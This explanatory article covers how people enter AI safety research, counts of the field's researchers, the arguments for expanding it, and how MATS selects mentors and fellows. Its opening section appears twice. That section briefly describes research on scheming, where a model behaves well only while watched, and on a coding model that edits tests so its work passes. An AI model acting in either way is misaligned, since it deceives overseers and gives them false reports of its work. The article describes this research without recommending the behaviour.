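# Expanding the AI Safety Research Workforce and the Capacity of Senior Mentors

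## What AI safety research is and how people enter it

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. One group in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, works on "scheming", in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues something else when they are not. Fellows in the group may measure how far a model pursues whatever its overseers check rather than what its developers wanted, as in the familiar case of a coding model that edits the test instead of repairing the program. They may also build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions.

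Governance researchers study the rules and institutions around AI systems. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, for example, has proposed using tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to make AI companies liable for harm their systems may cause. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024) names Weil's work as a highlight of the fellowship, which draws experienced academics from outside computer science. Much governance work is less scholarly and consists of explaining technical matters to officials in meetings, memos and briefs. Technical and governance researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, at think tanks such as RAND, in universities, and in government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

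### From a first course to a job

There is no licence or standard degree for this work. Fellowships are the default way in for researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing about hiring in the field. Shorter programmes have developed to prepare people for these fellowships. Ines, a hypothetical newcomer, is a software engineer who writes good Python and knows roughly how companies train language models, but has never done research.

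Ines starts with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free, donor-funded online course of 30 hours that she can finish in six days or spread over six weeks. BlueDot selects participants from written applications. In each unit she reads and writes for two or three hours, then joins a two-hour video call with about eight other participants and an expert facilitator. She learns what the open problems are and what researchers have tried so far: training on human feedback, looking inside models, testing them for dangerous behaviour, and limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. A classmate headed for policy could take BlueDot's free 25-hour *Frontier AI Governance* course. Neither of them will have produced any research by this point. Ines could then do BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project*, a further 25 hours with a one-hour check-in each week, which might give her a first piece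 of work to show.

The next step is a skills bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, takes about 30 people at a time in London. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. Participants mostly work in pairs on coding exercises. They build and train a transformer (the design behind current language models) and examine its internals, spend a week on reinforcement learning and another on model evaluations, and finish with a one-week project of their own. ARENA selects participants by application form, coding test and interview. It covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, so Ines needs savings or an understanding employer.

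If she has neither and lives in Asia or the Pacific, she could take TARA, which teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in cities across the region. Of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked, nine had a fellowship or a safety job within a year. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and there is no comparison group, so we can't tell how much difference the programme made compared with what the same people would have done without it.

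The exercises in courses and bootcamps have known answers, so a teaching assistant who took the course the previous year can check them. The same syllabus can serve thirty people or three thousand.

A mentored research fellowship is a fixed-length programme in which a newcomer, the fellow, does a research project under an experienced researcher, the mentor. Nobody knows the answer to the research question beforehand, and the fellow learns to take it from a vague idea to a written result. Pivotal runs for nine weeks, ERA for ten, LASR Labs for thirteen, and MATS for ten or twelve depending on the season. Pivotal pays fellows £6,000 to £8,000, and LASR Labs pays £11,000. In its winter 2027 round, MATS pays $6,400 a month and also provides housing, meals and a computing budget. The money comes largely from philanthropic funders.

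Programme staff usually screen applications first. At MATS, mentors then review the remaining applicants, often interview them, and rank those they would like to work with. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate at many research fellowships below 3%, based on its author's own count, which was unpublished at the time. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, a month before the ninth round of the ARENA bootcamp began, so anyone who wants to list that round on their application has to wait for a later MATS cohort.

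A fellow whose project goes well can usually continue it. MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 round that its extension lasts six to twelve months and that about three quarters of fellows continue into it, based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. The alternative is a grant, whose recipients are chosen by the funder's reviewers. Sources range from BlueDot's small "Rapid Grants" to the international fund described in AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Having worked on someone else's agenda helps here too. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants and wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones.

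Then Ines applies for jobs, and the employer both selects and pays. At the large AI companies she should aim for research posts, because the companies tend to have their existing engineers put safety methods into production. If she took every stage at its full length with no gaps, the route would take between eleven and seventeen months, most of it in the extension. Real routes have gaps and rejections, and some are much shorter, because MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety and accepts people who skipped all the stages before it.

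### What a mentor supplies

Ines could learn most of the coding from public materials such as ARENA's online curriculum. Without a mentor, she would miss things that are harder to write down.

A research project starts with the choice of a problem. Neel Nanda leads work at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. A learner may find a bug in an experiment within minutes but may not know for months whether the question was worth an experiment. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them, therefore grows slowly. Nanda advises beginners to work around their lack of it by making a small extension to a published paper or taking a problem from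 a mentor. Some MATS mentors assign the direction, some offer a short list, and one biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose nearly anything, subject to the mentor's agreement.

A mentor can also recognize a dead end early. For small explorations, Nanda advises learners to try another approach if two hours have taught them nothing, and says they can change the problem after two or three failed approaches. Ines can apply this rule alone, but it helps much less with a whole research direction because, as Nanda warns, novices often become convinced of an idea before they are able to doubt a bad one. A mentor who has watched three similar projects fail can warn her at the weekly meeting in week two, before she spends another seven weeks on the idea.

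Mentors also give feedback on plans and half-finished results as well as the final paper. A facilitator can check whether an exercise is right, but judging whether an experiment supports what Ines has written about it requires someone who has done such experiments. Several MATS mentors commit to commenting on design and results between meetings.

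## What AI safety research is and how people enter it

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. One group in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, studies "scheming", in which a model behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues something else when they are not. Fellows may measure how far a model works towards whatever its overseers check rather than what its developers wanted, as when a coding model edits the test instead of repairing the program. They may also build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions.

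Governance researchers study the rules and institutions around AI systems. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, for example, has proposed using tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, to make AI companies liable for harm their systems may cause. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024) names Weil's work as a highlight of PIBBSS, a fellowship that draws experienced academics from outside computer science. Much governance work is less scholarly and consists of explaining technical matters to officials in meetings, memos and briefs. Technical and governance researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, think tanks such as RAND, universities, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

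### From a first course to a job

There is no licence or standard degree for this work. The default way in for researchers is a fellowship, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Several shorter programmes prepare people for the fellowships. Ines, a hypothetical software engineer, writes good Python, knows roughly how companies train language models, and has never done research.

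Ines starts with BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course that she can finish in six days or spread over six weeks. In each unit she reads and writes for two or three hours, then joins a two-hour video call with about eight other participants and an expert facilitator. She learns what the open problems are and what researchers have tried so far: training on human feedback, looking inside models, testing them for dangerous behaviour, and limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. BlueDot selects participants from applications, and its donors fund the course. A classmate who plans to work in policy could take BlueDot's free 25-hour *Frontier AI Governance* course. Neither of them has produced any research by this point. Ines could then take BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project*, a further 25 hours of work with a one-hour check-in each week, which might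 give her a first piece of research to show.

The next step is a skills bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, takes about 30 people at a time in London. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. Participants mostly work in pairs on coding exercises. They build and train a transformer (the design behind current language models) and examine its internals. They also spend a week on reinforcement learning, another on model evaluations, and a final week on a project of their own. ARENA's staff select participants by application form, coding test and interview. They cover travel, housing and food but pay no stipend, so Ines needs savings or an understanding employer.

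If she has neither but lives in Asia or the Pacific, TARA may be an option. It teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in cities across the region. Of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked, nine had a fellowship or a safety job within a year. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and there is no comparison group, so the result doesn't show the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what these people did and what they would have done without it.

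Most exercises in a course or bootcamp have known answers, so a teaching assistant who took the course last year can check them. The same syllabus works for thirty people or three thousand.

A mentored research fellowship is a programme of fixed length in which a newcomer, the fellow, researches an unanswered question under an experienced researcher, the mentor. Pivotal runs for nine weeks, ERA for ten, LASR Labs for thirteen, and MATS for ten or twelve depending on the season. Fellows learn to turn a vague idea into a written result. Pivotal pays them £6,000 to £8,000 and LASR Labs pays £11,000. MATS pays $6,400 a month in its winter 2027 round and also provides housing, meals and a computing budget. It depends on philanthropic donors for the money.

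MATS staff screen the applications, then mentors review the remaining applicants, often interview them, and rank the ones they would like to work with. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate at many research fellowships below 3%, based on its author's own count, which was unpublished at the time. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, a month before the ninth round of the ARENA bootcamp began, so anyone who wants to include that round on their application has to wait for a later MATS cohort.

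A fellow whose project goes well can usually continue it. MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 round that its extension lasts six to twelve months and that about three quarters of fellows go on to it, selected on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. The alternative is a grant, with recipients chosen by the funder's reviewers. Sources range from BlueDot's "Rapid Grants" to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, through which an international coalition pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Having worked on someone else's research agenda helps here too. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new ones.

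Then Ines applies for jobs, where the employer both selects and pays her. At the large AI companies she should aim for research posts, because the companies tend to give the job of putting safety methods into production to engineers they already employ. If she took every stage at its full length with no gaps, reaching this point would take her between eleven and seventeen months, most of it in the extension. Real routes include gaps and rejections. Some are also much shorter, because MATS does not require experience in AI safety, so a strong applicant can skip the course and the bootcamp.

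### What a mentor supplies

Ines could learn most of the coding alone from ARENA's online materials, but what a mentor would add is harder to write down.

Choosing a research problem is hard for beginners. Neel Nanda leads work at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. His *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback on them. A bug in an experiment may show up within minutes, but whether the question deserved an experiment may stay unclear for months. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them, therefore grows slowly. Nanda advises beginners to work around their lack of it by making a small extension to a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Among MATS mentors, some assign the direction,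 some offer a short list, and one biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to propose their own.

A mentor can also recognize a dead end early. For small explorations, Nanda suggests trying another approach if two hours have taught you nothing, and feeling free to change the problem after two or three approaches fail. Ines can apply this rule by herself, but it helps much less with a whole research direction because, Nanda warns, novices often gain conviction before they learn to doubt bad ideas. A mentor who has watched similar projects fail can tell her in week two, instead of week nine, that the direction is unlikely to work.

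Mentors also give feedback on drafts, including plans and half-finished results as well as the final paper. A facilitator can say whether an exercise is right, but it takes someone who has done similar experiments to judge whether an experiment supports what Ines has written about it. Several MATS mentors promise comments on design and results between meetings. The gap between reading and supervision may be even wider in governance. When John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, he heard that many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that reading alone will not teach them political timing or how to work with people who disagree.

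The last thing is a reference. Teichman's interviewees gave more weight to their own experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic letters count for little because professors routinely call their students brilliant. Employers will believe a reference from a mentor they know who has supervised enough fellows to compare them. Even so, some employers find a three-month project too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

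A mentor is still not strictly necessary. Most of Nanda's guide is written for readers without one, and it recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. The essay *AGI safety career advice* tells beginners to make finding a mentor their main priority, but it acknowledges that people occasionally do great work without one and suggests that people without one pick research with fast feedback. Trial and error can replace much of a mentor's judgement if the learner has time, and peers can read drafts. A mentor's reference looks hardest to replace, because it has to come from someone employers already trust.

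### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

How much mentoring a newcomer needs depends on what sort of researcher she is going to be. yams and Jones, who work at MATS, interviewed 31 senior people in the field in 2024 and came away with three types, which many field-builders now use. (Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or organisation of people in a field, as distinct from doing its research.)

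An Iterator runs experiments quickly on an existing agenda and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The main example yams and colleagues give is Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. A Connector links theory to experiment and creates new agendas for others to work on, as Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, has done. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing, communicating and keeping projects moving. The research managers at MATS are a good example because they help fellows plan, stay on schedule and get unstuck, so the mentor doesn't have to. People move between the types as they gain experience, and yams and colleagues say that many senior researchers fit none of them neatly.

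A short fellowship suits an Iterator well. Selectors can identify one from a record of papers or code, or from how fast she finishes a timed programming test. She arrives with most of the skill she needs, the mentor has a question ready, and ten weeks of experiments may well produce something they can publish. MATS takes roughly this approach. Because learning to contribute to the field takes years, the programme relies on choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there".

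Training programmes suit Connectors poorly. Connectors develop by reading widely and arguing with experienced people, often for years and with little to show along the way. The most widely accepted way to recognise one is through a series of long conversations with several experts over several weeks, which nobody can do for thousands of applicants. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, said a programme for Connectors should ideally last 12 to 24 months. He added that MATS chooses fellows to suit its mentors' preferences, not for their original ideas, and that its training concentrates on scientific and engineering skills. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate their own progress, they reported an average gain of 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste, against 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these are consistent with taste being slow to learn.

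The objection about length is somewhat weaker now than when Kidd wrote. The extension lasted four months then, but a fellow who now takes the full twelve-month extension gets a total of nearly fifteen months, which is within Kidd's range. The objection about selection still applies, because a mentor choosing among applicants has good reason to prefer the one who will help with the mentor's own project.

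Amplifiers have the least need for a fellowship, because they learn mostly on the job, often in other industries, and safety organisations often hire them with little background in AI safety. An organisation starts to need amplifiers once it nears the equivalent of 20 full-time staff and its founders can no longer manage everybody themselves.

In 2024 most employers wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors. Teichman found the same preference in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations he spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Hiring managers' forecasts are not strong evidence, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. But if the forecasts are right, employers may soon have less demand for Iterators, the kind of researcher short fellowships are best at training.

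### The two claims

People who run and fund these programmes tend to think that the field needs many more researchers, because the possible harm is large and few people work on preventing it. They also tend to think that mentor capacity, the number of newcomers that the field's mentors can supervise well at one time, limits how fast the field can add researchers. *AGI safety career advice* says that "Alignment is mentorship-constrained". The 2024 interviewers tested the related belief that a lack of research leaders was the main bottleneck. They found that this was only partly true and that the lack was mostly a problem at mid-sized organisations. The shortage of supervisors carried much more weight in the interviews of late 2025.

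If both beliefs are true, recruiting more people like Ines mainly lengthens the queue for fellowships. The field then has to produce mentors faster or find ways for newcomers to do useful work with less of mentors' time. If mentors are not the limit, more money and more places would be enough.

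## How many people work on AI safety, and the case for many more

The case for many more AI safety researchers rests partly on how few there are now. The most detailed public counts come from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit that counts two half-time workers as one. About 300 were in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he put the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The 2025 non-technical count includes campaigners such as Pause AI and regulators such as the European AI Office, as well as governance researchers.

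McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He estimated the number of staff at each organisation from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn, and its research and who wrote it, and he describes the result as "an intuitive guess". His technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. The largest are AISI with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. He fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals of technical staff from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year.

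Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. A field-builder who collected writing on AI safety hiring in April 2026 found no reliable new headcount and asked others to produce one. The nearest substitutes are rough estimates from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit. In February 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi argued in its article *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that 1,100 might be too low, and estimated that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks. The organisation's career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000.

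### How far to trust the count

The growth rate is the weakest part. McAleese knew only how large each organisation was in 2025, so he gave it that size in every year since its founding. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards and 40 at Anthropic from its first year. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work. McAleese's model gives about 50, which he agreed was too high.

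Under this assumption the field grows only when someone founds an organisation, so the curve comes out too flat. The organisations on his list that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, and growing from 386 to 604 in three years is 16% a year. Starting from his 2022 estimate of 300 gives 26%, but that estimate used a shorter list and included about 80 independent and other researchers whom the later list mostly leaves out. The midpoint, 21%, is a reasonable working figure, but the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower.

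The rise in the non-technical count from 100 to 500 is even weaker evidence of growth. In 2022, after readers complained that he was counting people who did not work on AI safety, McAleese cut his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge to about four. In 2025 he listed 25. A researcher at the centre told him that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, which would be about six people.

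Most complaints about McAleese's 2025 count of technical researchers were that it was too low. He listed ten people at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a member of CHAI put the number at about 18. The same person noted that the count left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. A larger gap is that it omitted academics who work entirely on safety but belong to no safety organisation. McAleese accepted this point. In a 2024 forum discussion of his first count, he had already guessed that safety work in universities had grown faster than the new organisations. He also overcounted somewhat, since the technical list includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train or house researchers.

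Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for past years, and inferred that the 2025 figure might need to rise by 50 to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200. That inference is weaker than it looks, because part of the upward revision comes from the constant-size assumption, which inflates the figures for past years but doesn't affect the current one.

Safety staff at the AI companies are the hardest to count. McAleese counts 85 technical safety researchers across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for their numbers in early 2026, they declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. She reports 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, in *Do AI companies care about safety as much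 as they claim to?* (2026). Glass.ai used a much broader definition than McAleese, which included people who secure AI systems against attack, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called the figures too low but again declined to give their own.

### Safety papers from outside the dedicated organisations

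Conference papers show some of the people whom a list of organisations misses. Researchers with a small grant from BlueDot used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. There were nine in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026 there were already 999 (8.3%), with NeurIPS still to come.

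The group then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers (16%) the group could retrieve from 2026. Papers without such a link therefore account for about 85% of the growth. The group thinks it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would barely change the result.

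It is less clear how much of this work is aimed at serious harm from advanced AI. Readers often can't tell from an abstract why someone did the research, and the group concedes that some of the papers are only loosely relevant to realistic risks. Three fifths of the papers are on interpretability (657), alignment training (457) or adversarial robustness (298), which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. All three topics also interest ordinary machine-learning researchers. Only nine papers are on control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, and five are on model organisms. These counts are low partly because researchers often publish such work as reports and blog posts. But outsiders also seem to have moved into some parts of the field and left others almost entirely to the dedicated organisations.

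McAleese's figure is therefore best read as a count of the staff of organisations dedicated to AI safety, plus a few university groups and company teams. The number of people who do some safety research is probably several times larger.

### How long it would take to reach 10,000

According to the 80,000 Hours career guide, probably fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. So 10,000 is a natural target for anyone who wants as many people working on safety as on development. If the safety field starts with 604 technical FTEs and grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches 10,000 after ln(10,000/604) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

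| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to reach 10,000 | Year, counting from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.6 years | 14.7 years | about 2040 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 8.3 years | about 2033 |
| 100% | 1 year | 4.0 years | about 2029 |

The field's starting size matters less than its growth rate. If McAleese missed half of the field and the true figure was 1,208, the field would reach any given size one doubling sooner, which is 3.6 years at 21% annual growth and one year at 100%.

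The growth rate also determines how many newcomers the existing staff must absorb. At 21% a year, there is about one newcomer for every five people. If the field doubles every year, there is one for every person, including those who arrived only the year before. In the final year before 2029, the field would have to absorb more than 4,800 people, eight times its technical staff in 2025. It may well run out of mentors long before then.

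### The argument for expansion

The case for many more people needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm.
2. Few people work on preventing it, compared with AI development and with other causes.
3. Useful work is going undone.
4. New recruits would do that work.
5. They would do it in time.

Expert estimates give some support to the claim that the stakes are high, but they vary widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, cited by 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has called such worries "preposterous".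 Nobody has a track record of predicting events like this, so none of these estimates deserves much trust. But the argument doesn't depend on a high estimate. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. To reject the premise that the stakes are high, you have to think the risk is far below even the superforecasters' figure.

Whether the field is small depends on what you compare it with. The 604 technical FTEs in AI safety amount to about one for every 16 or 17 of the 10,000 frontier researchers. Some estimates of the number of people advancing AI run to 100,000, but these include many who apply existing methods and don't advance the most capable systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US postings for AI development jobs since 2010, but this figure counts postings rather than people,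 and many of the jobs consist of adapting or deploying existing models.

The development side also seems to be growing faster. The number of different authors at NeurIPS rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, or 39% a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which summarises Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's work in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). If developers grew at 35% a year and safety staff at 21%, the ratio of safety staff to developers would fall by about two fifths in five years. But safety's share of conference papers has risen more than fivefold since 2023, so the claim that safety is falling behind holds better for dedicated safety organisations than for published research.

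Other causes employ many more people. According to 80,000 Hours, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organisation has over 8,000. In the comments on McAleese's count, one reader made a similar comparison with climate jobs, and another replied that those were not research jobs. The same objection applies to much of the work at these two organisations. McAleese preferred to compare the field with research projects, which in his list ranged from Newton working alone to the Apollo programme, with roughly 400,000 people. Both kinds of comparison show at most that the world has put far more people on other problems when it thought them important enough, not how many people AI safety needs.

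There is decent evidence that AI safety work is going undone. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer that AI capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He gave the example of hacking, where models' usefulness to attackers had grown faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The 80,000 Hours career guide estimates that for many AI risks other than loss of control, tens of people work on each. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and some say they pass over promising projects because they lack time to assess them.

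More researchers would not necessarily fix all of this. An AI company may know about a safety method and not use it because it is costly or slow, in which case a law or a customer needs to require it. This is an argument for recruiting more people into governance, and perhaps a weaker one for recruiting more technical researchers.

Plenty of people seem willing to work on AI safety. Fellowships turn away the great majority of applicants, and field-builders expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of the entire field, technical and non-technical. If most of those people found full-time safety jobs, the field would triple in a year, whereas at 21% growth it would add about 130 technical posts. This comparison overstates the gap, because some fellows do several programmes, some are part-time or return to a degree, and McAleese's count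 is too low. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless many fellows do not find a full-time job in the field. A shortage of jobs and of people able to supervise therefore probably limits the field more than a shortage of willing people.

Timing is the least certain premise. When 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of tasks as people can, about five years away. At 21% growth, the field would reach 10,000 people around 2040, well after that. Ines, who might need up to 17 months to reach her first job, would have three or four years of useful work before the forecast date. Someone who starts in 2029 might have one year. If timelines are short, the first few hundred additional people are far more valuable than the last few thousand, and training people quickly matters more than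 eventually building a large field. AI systems may also take over much of the research before the newcomers are ready. If timelines are longer, slow growth has time to make a difference, and the case for building a much larger field is stronger.

### Objections

Doubling the number of researchers in a field may not double its progress. The argument for adding people because a field is small already assumes this. If each doubling adds the same amount of progress, one more person adds about 16 times as much to a field of 604 as to a field of 10,000, which is why neglected problems look attractive. But growing from 604 to 10,000 researchers takes only about four doublings, so it would add about four times as much progress as the first doubling.

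Some people in the field are more pessimistic and cite Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of contributors produces half of the output. By this rule, 20 people produce half the output in a field of 400, and doubling that number to 40 would take a field of 1,600. In 2022, McAleese analyzed posts on the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish, and found that the number of people who write *X* posts is roughly inversely proportional to *X* to the power 2.3. For every 80 people with one post, there are about 16 with two and six with three. If the distribution keeps this shape as the field grows, doubling the number of people doubles the number of posts and the number of prolific authors.

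That is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that later recruits resemble earlier ones. It also measures posts, and McAleese himself warned that more posts need not mean faster progress. Additional people help most where a problem splits into parts they can work on separately, such as testing many models for many dangerous abilities. Finding a new approach to alignment may not split so easily.

A more serious worry is that expansion helps the AI companies, which hire many safety researchers. Someone who joins to work on safety can later move to making models more capable, or may do safety work that mainly helps sell the product. A salary and company shares may also make them reluctant to warn the public. In a November 2025 debate about how to expand the field, one critic argued that the companies had pushed large numbers of safety researchers into drastically understating the risks.

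The evidence for such pressure is mostly anecdotal. Olson recalls that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year. She also quotes the farewell note of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". These cases show that the pressure exists, but both became public because people left or spoke up, so nobody can say how many other researchers felt it and kept quiet.

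Supporters of expansion reply that the companies were already growing two- or threefold a year and would not stop for lack of safety recruits. They add that someone has to do safety work on the most capable models, which are inside the companies. The relative sizes of the two fields also support their case. Suppose a recruit's effect is proportional to the percentage by which she enlarges her field, so that she adds one part in 604 to safety or one part in 10,000 to development. If a given percentage increase in development does as much harm as the same increase in safety does good, about 94% of recruits would have to end up advancing AI before expansion did net harm.

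I would not lean on that figure, and neither should a funder: it treats everyone as average.

 A single idea from a safety researcher can speed up development more than a hundred ordinary engineers could.

Some safety work may have done this already. Training on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots helpful enough to sell. Critics make a similar complaint about interpretability, because people who understand a model's internals can also find its inefficiencies. They cite Hyena, an alternative to the attention mechanism in transformers that needs less compute. Its designers used interpretability benchmarks to guide their work. Interpretability and alignment training together account for 48% of the safety papers in the conference dataset, so the objection applies to a large part of the field.

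The usual reply is that overseers need the same tools to detect deception or to make a model follow instructions at all. This is true of only some projects, so the objection is more about what recruits work on than how many there are. Tests for dangerous abilities and methods of control are less useful to a developer who wants a faster or cheaper model, and there are few papers on them. A funder who takes the objection seriously could pay for places in those areas rather than in interpretability.

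Finally, fast growth may lower standards. The critic from the November 2025 debate thought the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and claimed half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival by the end of the programme. He also expected a large pool of rejected applicants to learn how to game the selection. A leader of MATS disputed this, citing rising coding test scores and mentor ratings. The acceptance rate also fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, but this is weak evidence, because an increase in unsuitable applicants would also lower it.

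MATS and the critic were partly measuring different things. MATS's figures track skill at running experiments, which most of its mentors want, while the critic cared more about whether fellows understood the problem they were meant to solve. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts said he met fewer very impressive people in the later one, but also fewer who were clearly out of their depth. He said some fellows in the later cohort had hardly thought about extinction risk, though most were very concerned about it.

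## MATS: how a mentored research fellowship works

MATS is the largest research fellowship in AI safety, according to Kidd. It publishes more about itself than most similar programs do, so a reader can follow one cohort from start to finish and see how much mentor time it requires.

### Choosing the mentors

MATS picks its mentors first and then admits fellows to suit them. For the Winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers asked to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the researchers out of ten, with a median of four ratings per researcher. MATS usually accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and added some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It also used the ratings to help decide how many fellows each mentor got.

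MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the project. One reader objected that MATS described its advisers as a group without naming them, so outsiders could not judge whether to trust them. The objection is fair, because every later choice depends on the advisers' choices.

Many researchers were clearly willing to mentor in Winter 2023–24, but they had other work to do. Mentors volunteer their time, and in a survey of that winter's mentors, 95% said that one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. For 20%, it would also have reduced the time they gave their other fellows.

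### Choosing the fellows

Until recently, each mentor or small group of mentors with a shared agenda (a "stream") ran its own selection. MATS's retrospective on the Winter 2023–24 programme (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) gives examples of the tests. Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and submit their progress. He gave 30 of them five weeks of online training, ending with a research sprint in pairs, and kept ten. Another mentor asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change with random jumps. Mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and 63 of the 429 applicants got in. MATS said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because a weak fellow uses up a mentor's time.

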